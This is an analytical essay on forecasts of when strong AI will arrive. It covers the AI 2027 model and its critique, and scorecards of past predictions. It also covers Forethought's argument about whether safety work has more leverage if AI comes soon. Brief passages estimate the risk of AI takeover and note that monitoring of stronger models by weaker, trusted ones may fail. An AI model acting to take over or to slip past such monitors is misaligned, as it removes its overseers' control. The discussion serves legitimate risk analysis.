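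The authors considered more than the February date in making their own forecasts. They all expect SAR to arrive sometime in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

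### Other forecasters

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is a little more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks the recent moves towards earlier dates are broadly right, but that many people should have made them months before, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already disclosing. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

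The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more sharply. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By mid-November he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He bases this partly on AI's rapid progress in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

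One reader replied that people who use AI in their jobs every day see nothing of the sort. Patel concedes part of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. How soon strong AI arrives therefore depends a good deal on whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended ones. METR's evidence can't settle this, because it mostly concerns well-specified tasks.

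Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if development does not slow (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He puts the risk of an actual AI takeover in 2027 at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). Only the first estimate is a timeline for strong AI, because the second concerns what AI would do rather than what it could do.

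Some forecasts that strong AI will arrive soon do not rely on METR's report. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was a 60% or greater chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark could see work at Anthropic that most forecasters cannot, but he also had a stake in the company's success.

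The AI researcher Ege Erdil remains sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the forecasts from his debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that either one warranted serious planning.

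### Different definitions or different beliefs?

The table groups the main forecasts by milestone. Forecasts for the same milestone can differ because the forecasters hold different beliefs or saw different evidence. Much of the difference between forecasts for different milestones comes from how the milestones are defined.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | METR's report |
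|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Median November 2027 | Before |
| Automated Coder | Halstead | August 2026 | Median January 2029 | Before |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | August 2026 | Median January 2030 | Before |
| AI that can build its successor unaided | Clark | May 2026 | At least 60% by end of 2028 | Before |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Probably in 2027 | After |
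| SAR | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | After |
| AI that can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | After |
| AI as good as the best experts in every field | Patel | November 2026 | By 2030 | After |
| Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any expert | Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Above 50% before 2029 | After |
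| Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any expert | Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 | After |
| Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Christiano | November 2026 | 1 in 3 within a year | After |
| Transformative AI | Ord | Earlier in 2026 | Median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years | Before |
| Full automation | Erdil | November 2026 | Median 2040 | After |
| Machines better than people at every task | Surveyed AI researchers | 2023 | Median 2047 | Before |
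| Full automation of labour | Surveyed AI researchers | 2023 | Median 2116 | Before |

The August forecasts for an Automated Coder are the clearest example of forecasters holding different beliefs. Three colleagues used the same definition and much the same evidence, but their medians differed by more than two years. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. By November, all three expected SAR, the harder milestone, in 2027.

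Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about the same event, and both gave their numbers after METR had reported, so older evidence cannot explain Erdil's doubts. However, someone could accept both Erdil's 2040 date and the 2027 date for SAR by supposing that AI will take over AI research soon and most other work much later. Lifland and colleagues do not expect such a gap. They think SAR would quickly build systems able to do the rest, so they give the two milestones similar chances.

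Ord's 2038 date differs from the earliest dates in several ways. His threshold concerns AI's power to change the world, he is less confident about any date, and he wrote before METR's report. The surveyed researchers answered three years earlier, when AI did far less AI development work, so their dates are a poor guide to what the field believes now.

The point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, may be the milestone that matters most to anyone considering early action, but few people forecast it. Mowshowitz lists it among several events that people mean when they talk about timelines, along with the automation of AI research and the first large effects in the physical world. Donors, companies and governments have until the point of no return to act, and it need not coincide with the arrival of any particular AI system.

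Patel and the AI Futures Project now support the short timelines view. Erdil and Ord do not, but Erdil gives a 20% chance of AI better than any expert before 2029, and the lower end of Ord's interval implies a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years.

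## Are the short forecasts extreme and untested?

Critics say the forecasts used to justify early action are untested and extreme, meaning far from what most informed people expect. These complaints need separate answers, because a forecast's popularity doesn't show whether it has passed any tests.

### How far from the mainstream?

In 2020 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was about 2070. Anyone who then predicted it for 2031 was almost forty years ahead of the crowd. By early 2026 the median had moved to about 2033, so the same prediction was only two years ahead. Sarma and colleagues found movement in the same direction in surveys and models:

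| Source | Milestone | Older median | Newer median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |
| Models based on computing power | AGI or transformative AI | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (in 2025) |

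Metaculus needs checkable criteria, and the ones it uses set a lower bar than most definitions of AGI. Its dates are therefore earlier than forecasts for stricter milestones, but the lower bar does not explain why the forecast moved by 37 years.

Sceptics have also moved towards shorter timelines. In late 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AGI "a decade away". That sounded cautious at the time, but Sarma and colleagues point out that it was earlier than mainstream surveys had suggested in the 2010s. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks today's language models cannot reach human level without a new architecture. Even so, he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that members of a panel surveyed that spring had raised their expectations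 of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

Someone who now thinks strong AI will probably arrive by the end of 2031 therefore expects it a little earlier than Metaculus, seven to nine years earlier than Ord and Erdil, and sixteen years earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2023. That is at the early end of the range, but people with very different views of AI now give similar dates. A confident forecast for 2027 is much more unusual, and even Mowshowitz does not make one.

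Agreement among forecasters is limited evidence, because they do not reach their views independently. Many know one another, read the same few reports and work at AI companies or close to them. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead to shared errors. For example, if METR's study of Anthropic is wrong, many of November's forecasts will be wrong too.

### Ninety-five old predictions

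Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 past predictions of when AI would arrive. According to Sarma and colleagues, Armstrong and Sotala found the experts' predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Predictors tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they wrote. Such a date is convenient for predictors because it is near enough to interest people but far enough away that they may have retired by then.

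Some recent forecasts have broken this pattern. On Metaculus, the forecast time to AGI fell from 50 years to about seven. In the survey of researchers, however, the median forecast in 2023 was 24 years away, just inside the old range.

The study is a good reason to distrust the dates experts predict, whether 2047 or 2027. However, it rests on a small collection of mostly informal predictions with vague targets.

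### Why nobody can score the main question

Strong AI has not arrived yet, and if it does, it will arrive only once. Forecasters with good records on short-term, precise questions may be poor at long-term, vague ones. AI researchers know the technology but usually have no training in forecasting. Sarma and colleagues know of no evidence on how to weigh one kind of expertise against the other.

Weather forecasters have a similar problem with rare storms, but they have competing models and decades of practice. AGI forecasters have a handful of models, most of them built by one person or a small team. Nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results, check the code for errors or test other assumptions.

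Modest changes to a forecasting model's inputs can move its predicted date by decades. Cotra's influential 2020 model, for instance, depends on how much computation the human brain performs, and estimates of that differ by orders of magnitude. A reader who starts with a different guess about the brain has little reason to accept the model's answer.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are not much more reliable. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and within three years GPT-4 had reached 86%, close to the score of human experts. But when researchers deleted one of the answer options from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test during training. OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them and their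 solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry tried to keep. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may attract money and talent that bring it closer. They may also frighten governments into slowing AI development, which could make the forecasts wrong.

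Sarma and colleagues rate the available signals as follows:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Necessary for capable AI but not sufficient |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the participants are not representative |
| Continued gains from larger models | Medium | May end if methods change |
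| Predictions of a particular year | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to inputs |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. Two of the high ratings look generous even so. The review itself observes that the companies investing most are often the ones making the boldest claims, and that they may be spending out of fear of a rival. The movement of forecasts is hardly independent either if forecasters copy one another. (The review has an unusual connection to the industry as well. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text, under the direction of RAND researchers who checked the references.)

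### How the nearer forecasts did

People have also made many predictions about what AI would do by 2025 or 2026, and these can be scored. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events). He also scored his own forecasts, including some he made as a member of a forecasting panel from August 2025.

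| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
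| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: median about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen. His own two clear misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, both greatly underestimated progress. His other three formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, though he thinks his median of $225 billion for revenue may prove too high.

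The mathematics result is the most telling because the problem was open, so the AI system could not have memorised the answer from leaked test questions. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd was not a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. AI began improving faster in 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, expected the pace to slow at least partway back to its earlier rate. That one mistake could have made a whole set of forecasts too slow, so the misses are not separate pieces of evidence.

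Other scoring exercises have more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, at 40% against an outcome of 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the outcome 72.6%. All three forecasts underestimated progress, but the only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

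Earlier forecasts show the same pattern. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers of a large 2022 forecasting tournament reviewed the 38 questions settled by then. Participants had underestimated AI's scores on several benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. An older analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, also found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, but that they overestimated growth in computing power and research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

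Todd's results show something similar. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So people have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but their caution about the wider economy has been accurate so far.

A few failed predictions sound worse than they are. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions of things AI would not do that year. One, made with 80% confidence, was that AI would not play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old. By June, a Claude model had finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours. But one in five predictions made at 80% confidence should fail, so a single failure is weak evidence about the forecaster.

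A forecast closer to strong AI itself will soon be tested. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. Todd thinks AI is arguably already beyond human level at solving mathematical problems, but Anthropic's forecast covers most disciplines. If it fails in the next few months, that will be evidence against a leading company's dates, but only weak evidence against forecasts for 2030.

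### Wrong in both directions

The AI Futures Project is a useful case because it publishes its revisions. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved like this:

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028, with 2027 the most likely year |
| Late 2025 | AGI | Median end of 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |

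Sarma and colleagues describe the first revision as a move from about 2027 to about 2030. They consider such revisions healthy and say the difference has "limited operational consequence". That may be true for a government that needs a plan for either date, but the difference matters to a donor deciding whether to spend everything next year.

A forecaster can reasonably move a date earlier and then later. A forecaster who knows that the next revision will be to a later date should already have made it, so honest revisions ought to be hard to predict. A date that slips by one year every year would be more suspicious, because its revisions are predictable.

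The latest surprise was large enough to count against the group's model. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group inferred in November. If a rival model had given it a 20% chance, the evidence would now favour the rival by at least five to one. The speed-up is itself an estimate, but if it is roughly right, the best-known model of short timelines was badly wrong within three months because it forecast progress that was too slow.

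The *AI 2027* scenario was also wrong in both directions. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the story, so it was somewhat too fast overall. Its revenue forecast was too low. In the story, the largest AI company is earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

These errors show that a careful group with good information can move its central date by two or three years within twelve months, so any plan that depends on one particular year has a very weak basis. They don't show whether 2027 is right or wrong.

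### The model behind *AI 2027*

The most thorough outside check of a timeline model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), which examines the code that the AI 2027 group published with its scenario. titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, claims no expertise in AI, but the criticism is mostly about modelling.

The code forecasts a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply. One of its two methods starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that AI completes 80% of the time. In early 2025 this was 15 minutes. In one version, given about 40% of the probability, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

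The times between doublings form a geometric series, and their sum is finite: 4.5 months divided by 0.1, or 45 months. After *t* months the time horizon is 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^−6.58, which grows as follows:

| Doublings | Months since the start | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | About 130 working years |
| 30 | 43.1 | About 134,000 working years |
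| Without end | 45 | Infinite |

The starting point therefore hardly matters. When one Reddit user changed the initial time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. titotal accepts that a curve may be a fair approximation for a while and still break down later. But the 10% figure has an enormous effect on the answer, and the original model used it with no uncertainty and little justification.

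The authors preferred the other method, which was supposed to begin with AI's scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. They had fitted a curve to those scores, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The group had also publicised a graph of its supposed forecast that did not come from the model.

Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo replied beneath the critique. They agreed that the graph was not representative, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth and paid titotal a $500 reward. They defended the rest, saying that some of the most important factors have no data and that leaving them out would also be a guess. They find it plausible that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, which would make growth accelerate. Even without that assumption, they put the chance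 of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

Outside readers disagreed about how much this mattered. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique, and its author had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to roughly zero when trying the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also welcomes the critique's substance, but argues that titotal sometimes asks for too close a match with past data.

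titotal drew six curves through METR's eleven data points, each with a plausible story behind it. Depending on the curve and the threshold, a superhuman coder would arrive in mid-2026, in 2035, at some date between or never. More than a year later, some of these curves can be checked. Going from 15 minutes to 3 hours takes about 3.6 doublings. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken 25 months, but AI did it in about 14. The slow, steady curve was therefore too slow.

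The two fastest curves were also wrong. Both predicted that by mid-2026 AI would complete tasks that take people six weeks, but it was still completing only tasks that take a few hours. One of these curves used an *AI 2027* author's own central values. Actual progress looks most like a plain exponential with a doubling time of about four months, which titotal had labelled the "new normal". On that curve, a superhuman coder arrives in mid-2027 or mid-2029, depending on which author's threshold one uses. However, one of the six curves flattens at ten hours, and it would have looked much the same so far.

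titotal was right that the model could not support so narrow a range of dates, and that it mostly gave numerical form to its authors' judgement. The critique did not show that the judgement was bad. The authors' central story, in which AI would soon write most code and then speed up AI research, has held up better than their equations.

### Does capability predict impact?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so forecasts of what it can do in a laboratory are a poor guide to when it will change the world. They say this would hold however fast AI methods improved.

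A review of about 50 ways in which institutions use statistics to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child abuse, found that most still used simple methods that were decades old. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of improvement needed careful testing on real roads. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

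AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most careful institutions, will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking anybody. The group also argues that most of the economy can lag behind without affecting its case, because its scenario needs only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI early. AI companies face little regulation and start using their own models at once.

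The evidence since then supports each side on different points. AI's share of work tasks has grown faster than most forecasters expected, but GDP and employment still show no large effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Self-reported gains can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Inside Anthropic, however, AI has spread quickly, and METR thinks it is now the main cause of faster progress there. The two sides still disagree about whether a few companies and governments could transform the world before everybody else has caught up.

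Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that human forecasters are already close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why that limit should be at the human level.

The gap between AI systems and the best human forecasters has almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The people won by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A year earlier they had won by about 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, writes that in 2025 he thought AI could not compete with the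 best forecasters, and that he now thinks it is close. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that superforecasters still lead one important ranking and that the ranking's longer-range questions remain open.

A tie does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, and is roughly what their theory implies if people really are near the limit. If AI pulls clearly ahead in 2027, they will have been wrong about one of the two areas they chose as safe examples. (The other was persuading people to act against their own interests.)

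They also distrust any probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can count past car accidents, they argue, but AI has no comparable record and no precise model to use instead. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war have the same weakness, and nobody concludes that governments should ignore nuclear war. It adds that in early March 2020 some people dismissed a Covid pandemic because the predictions relied on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. The group admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. Its argument shows that a lack of testing is no reason to treat a risk as zero, but it doesn't help us decide whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

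### What is left of the claim

The view that strong AI will probably arrive within about five years could fairly be called extreme in 2020, but not now. It still implies an earlier date than most published medians, but many of those predate the evidence of 2026, and even prominent doubters have moved much closer to it. It is still extreme to be nearly certain that strong AI will arrive in 2027.

The short forecasts of when strong AI will arrive are untested, and will remain so until it arrives or the predicted years pass without it. A forecast of 2047 is equally untested. On questions that already have answers, people who expected AI's abilities to improve quickly have generally been more accurate than those who expected slow progress, although the cautious were right about the economy. This is a reason to take the short forecasts seriously, but it does not validate any of the models that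 produce a particular year, and the best known of them has already been too fast and then too slow.

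## Is effort worth more if strong AI comes soon?

A planner who cannot tell whether strong AI will arrive in 2027 or 2045 may have good reason to prepare for 2027 if the same work would do more good in that case. This could be true even if 2027 is the less likely date. The oldest argument that safety work has more leverage if AI comes soon is that few people will have had time to do it.

### The argument from neglect

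Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put this argument into mathematical form. Nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, and reasonable guesses differ by factors of ten. Suppose the effort required is equally likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years, between 1,000 and 10,000, or between 10,000 and 100,000. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000 raises the chance of success from one third to two thirds. Raising it from two thirds to certainty takes ten times as much work, so each researcher-year there adds only a tenth as much. In general, the value of a little more work is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total work people will have done by the time they need the solution.

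He compared AI arriving within 20 years (*S*, for soon) with AI arriving in the five decades after that (*L*, for later). In his first model, the value of work on the early case relative to the later one is:

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

Here *p* is the probability of each case and *n* is how relevant today's work would be. Relevance favours the early case because people can see nearby problems more clearly. In estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work aimed at early AI therefore looked about three times as valuable, even though early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely.

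This model assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the other extreme, that a field made 1% larger now stays 1% larger permanently. In that model, the same researchers' median estimates make work on the later case about 50% more valuable than work on the early one. He expected the truth to lie somewhere in between.

The individual estimates were so scattered that the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 using the lowest reply to each question and 153 using the highest. But the probability of the early case has clearly changed as an input since 2015. It was low then, which counted against the early case, whereas anyone with short timelines now considers that case the more likely one.

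### Forethought's two products

In January 2026 Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill published a research note for Forethought, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. They accept that scenarios where AI arrives early are more neglected and riskier, but argue that these factors are only part of the calculation. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

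| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely a current leading US company | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project | The US and China are about equally likely |
| Progress afterwards | Very fast, and mostly in software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| The rest of society | Much as it was in early 2026 | Has had a decade to get used to AI | Has depended on AI for some time |
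| People working on AI safety | Well funded, but unable to spend most of the money in time | Eight more years to grow | Eighteen more years to grow, but perhaps few good uses for the money |

Effort can improve the long-term future in two ways, and the value of each is a product:

- **Preventing takeover:** the cut in the risk of AI takeover × the value of a future without takeover.
- **Improving the future:** the improvement in the value of that future × the chance of avoiding takeover.

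The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the gain from an action, for any one arrival date, as (*P*x − *P*b)*K*b + *P*x(*K*x − *K*b). *P* is the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale from 0 (AI takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The letter b means without the action, and x means with it.

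Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of avoiding AI takeover is 70% and that the future is worth 0.20 if that happens. Raising the chance to 71% adds 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 to the expected value, while raising the future's worth from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. Preventing takeover achieves much less if a handful of people then seize power, and plans for a fairer future achieve nothing if AI takes over first.

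### Is takeover risk easier to cut if AI comes soon?

Taylor and MacAskill expect takeover to be more likely if AI comes soon, mainly because progress would then be faster. The best available safety methods use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, and they work less well when each new model is far more capable than its monitor. However, an early superintelligence would probably learn from human writing, as today's models do, and so understand human values fairly well. A system that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games might be much harder to make safe.

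Higher risk makes effort more valuable, but only up to a point. Oscar Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks disaster is very likely should perhaps concentrate on the cases where success is still possible, which may be those where AI comes late. Suppose each unit of effort multiplies the odds of avoiding takeover by the same amount. If *P* is the probability of avoiding takeover, effort then raises it in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when *P* is 50% but only about 0.05 when *P* is 5% or 95%. If *P* is 50% when AI comes early and 95% when it comes late, effort raises it about five times as much in the early case. For a pessimist who thinks *P* is 5% in the early case and 50% in the late one, effort does about five times as much in the late case.

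If strong AI comes soon, that also favours people who now have access to its developers. Many safety researchers work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, so their ideas have a fair chance of being adopted. Taylor and MacAskill think these researchers would have much less influence over a government project, and even less if the leading developers were Chinese.

If AI comes later, the same community will be larger and should know more. People have analysed some of the dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the last few years. The effective altruism movement supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, and Forethought cites an estimate that its membership grew by 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020 and the money pledged by 24% a year up to 2021. The funding figure excludes $16.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose collapse in 2022 shows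 that such growth isn't guaranteed.

If the total amount of safety work has always grown at a steady 10% a year, it will be 1.1⁸, or 2.1, times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. At 25% a year, it will be 6.0 times as large. By Cotton-Barratt's rule, an extra researcher-year would then cut the risk two to six times as much if strong AI comes at the end of 2027 as it would if strong AI comes at the end of 2035. Governments and companies may add a great deal of safety work by 2035, which would make the difference larger.

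But the rule assumes that the extra work will be finished in time. If strong AI arrives at the end of 2027, a project started in December 2026 has 13 months, so one that needs 18 months is worth nothing, no matter how neglected its subject is. Taylor and MacAskill themselves think work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if strong AI is two to ten years away.

### How good would the future be?

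Leverage also depends on the value of the future that people would save. Taylor and MacAskill at first expected this value to be higher if AI came late, because progress would be slower and institutions would have more warning and could use AI to respond. They changed their minds mainly because of China, since they expect a future under authoritarian influence to be worse. They argue that the longer AI takes, the more time Chinese companies have to catch up and the more likely China is to make its own advanced chips. A late intelligence explosion would also depend more on building chip factories quickly, which China may do better than the United States.

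In the appendix, each author estimates four probabilities for each date. Each is conditional on people having avoided AI takeover and the failures in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
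| People with good enough values holding power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Product** | **0.210** | **0.275** | **0.157** | **0.0436** | **0.0681** | **0.0420** |

Extreme concentration means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are good enough if the people who hold them would reach the right conclusions after careful reflection. The last row covers failures such as societies fixing their values too early or groups with different values being unable to strike good bargains.

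For Taylor's 2027 case, the calculation is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.210. With the note's rounded products, the 2035 future is 1.29 times as valuable as the 2027 one for Taylor and 1.54 times as valuable for MacAskill. Without rounding, the ratios are 1.31 and 1.56.

The note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but multiplying the four rows gives 0.157, and rounding does not explain the difference. With the correction, her 2035 future is worth 1.75 times as much as her 2045 future, instead of 1.93 times. The order of her three dates stays the same.

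Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI research is automated by 2035. Leaving aside how likely each date is, these ratios imply that the researcher should prefer to prepare for 2027 only if doing so would cut the risk by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.6 on MacAskill's.

### Where the China estimate matters

Taylor shows some of the reasoning behind her top row. She gives China a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage at the three dates, and thinks such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. For the United States she puts the chance of dominance at 85%, 55% or 35%, and the risk that a dominant United States suffers a coup at 22%, 10% or 7%. Multiplying these out gives the following:

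| Date | Risk by way of China | Risk by way of the United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 19% | 24% |
| 2035 | 15% | 5.5% | 20.5% |
| 2045 | 25% | 2.5% | 27.5% |

The total danger changes little (she rounds the last total down to 25% in her table), but its source changes almost completely. In 2027, about four-fifths of it comes from an American coup, which people who argue for an American lead seldom mention.

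The figures for China are the authors' judgement, and the comparison depends heavily on them. If China posed no more risk than Taylor assigns to the United States at each date, her top row would rise from 79% to 92% to 94%. Her 2045 future would still come last, because she also scores it lower in the rows below, partly because of China. On the other hand, MacAskill wonders whether a state that controls information, as China does, might protect people from harmful ideas that AI spreads. He credits Taylor with this suggestion.

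### How fragile is the ranking?

Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two lower rows. Without them, the 2035 future would be worth only 1.04 times the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates and 1.06 times by MacAskill's. Yet the numbers in those rows have the least support. Taylor describes hers as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" about the bottom row.

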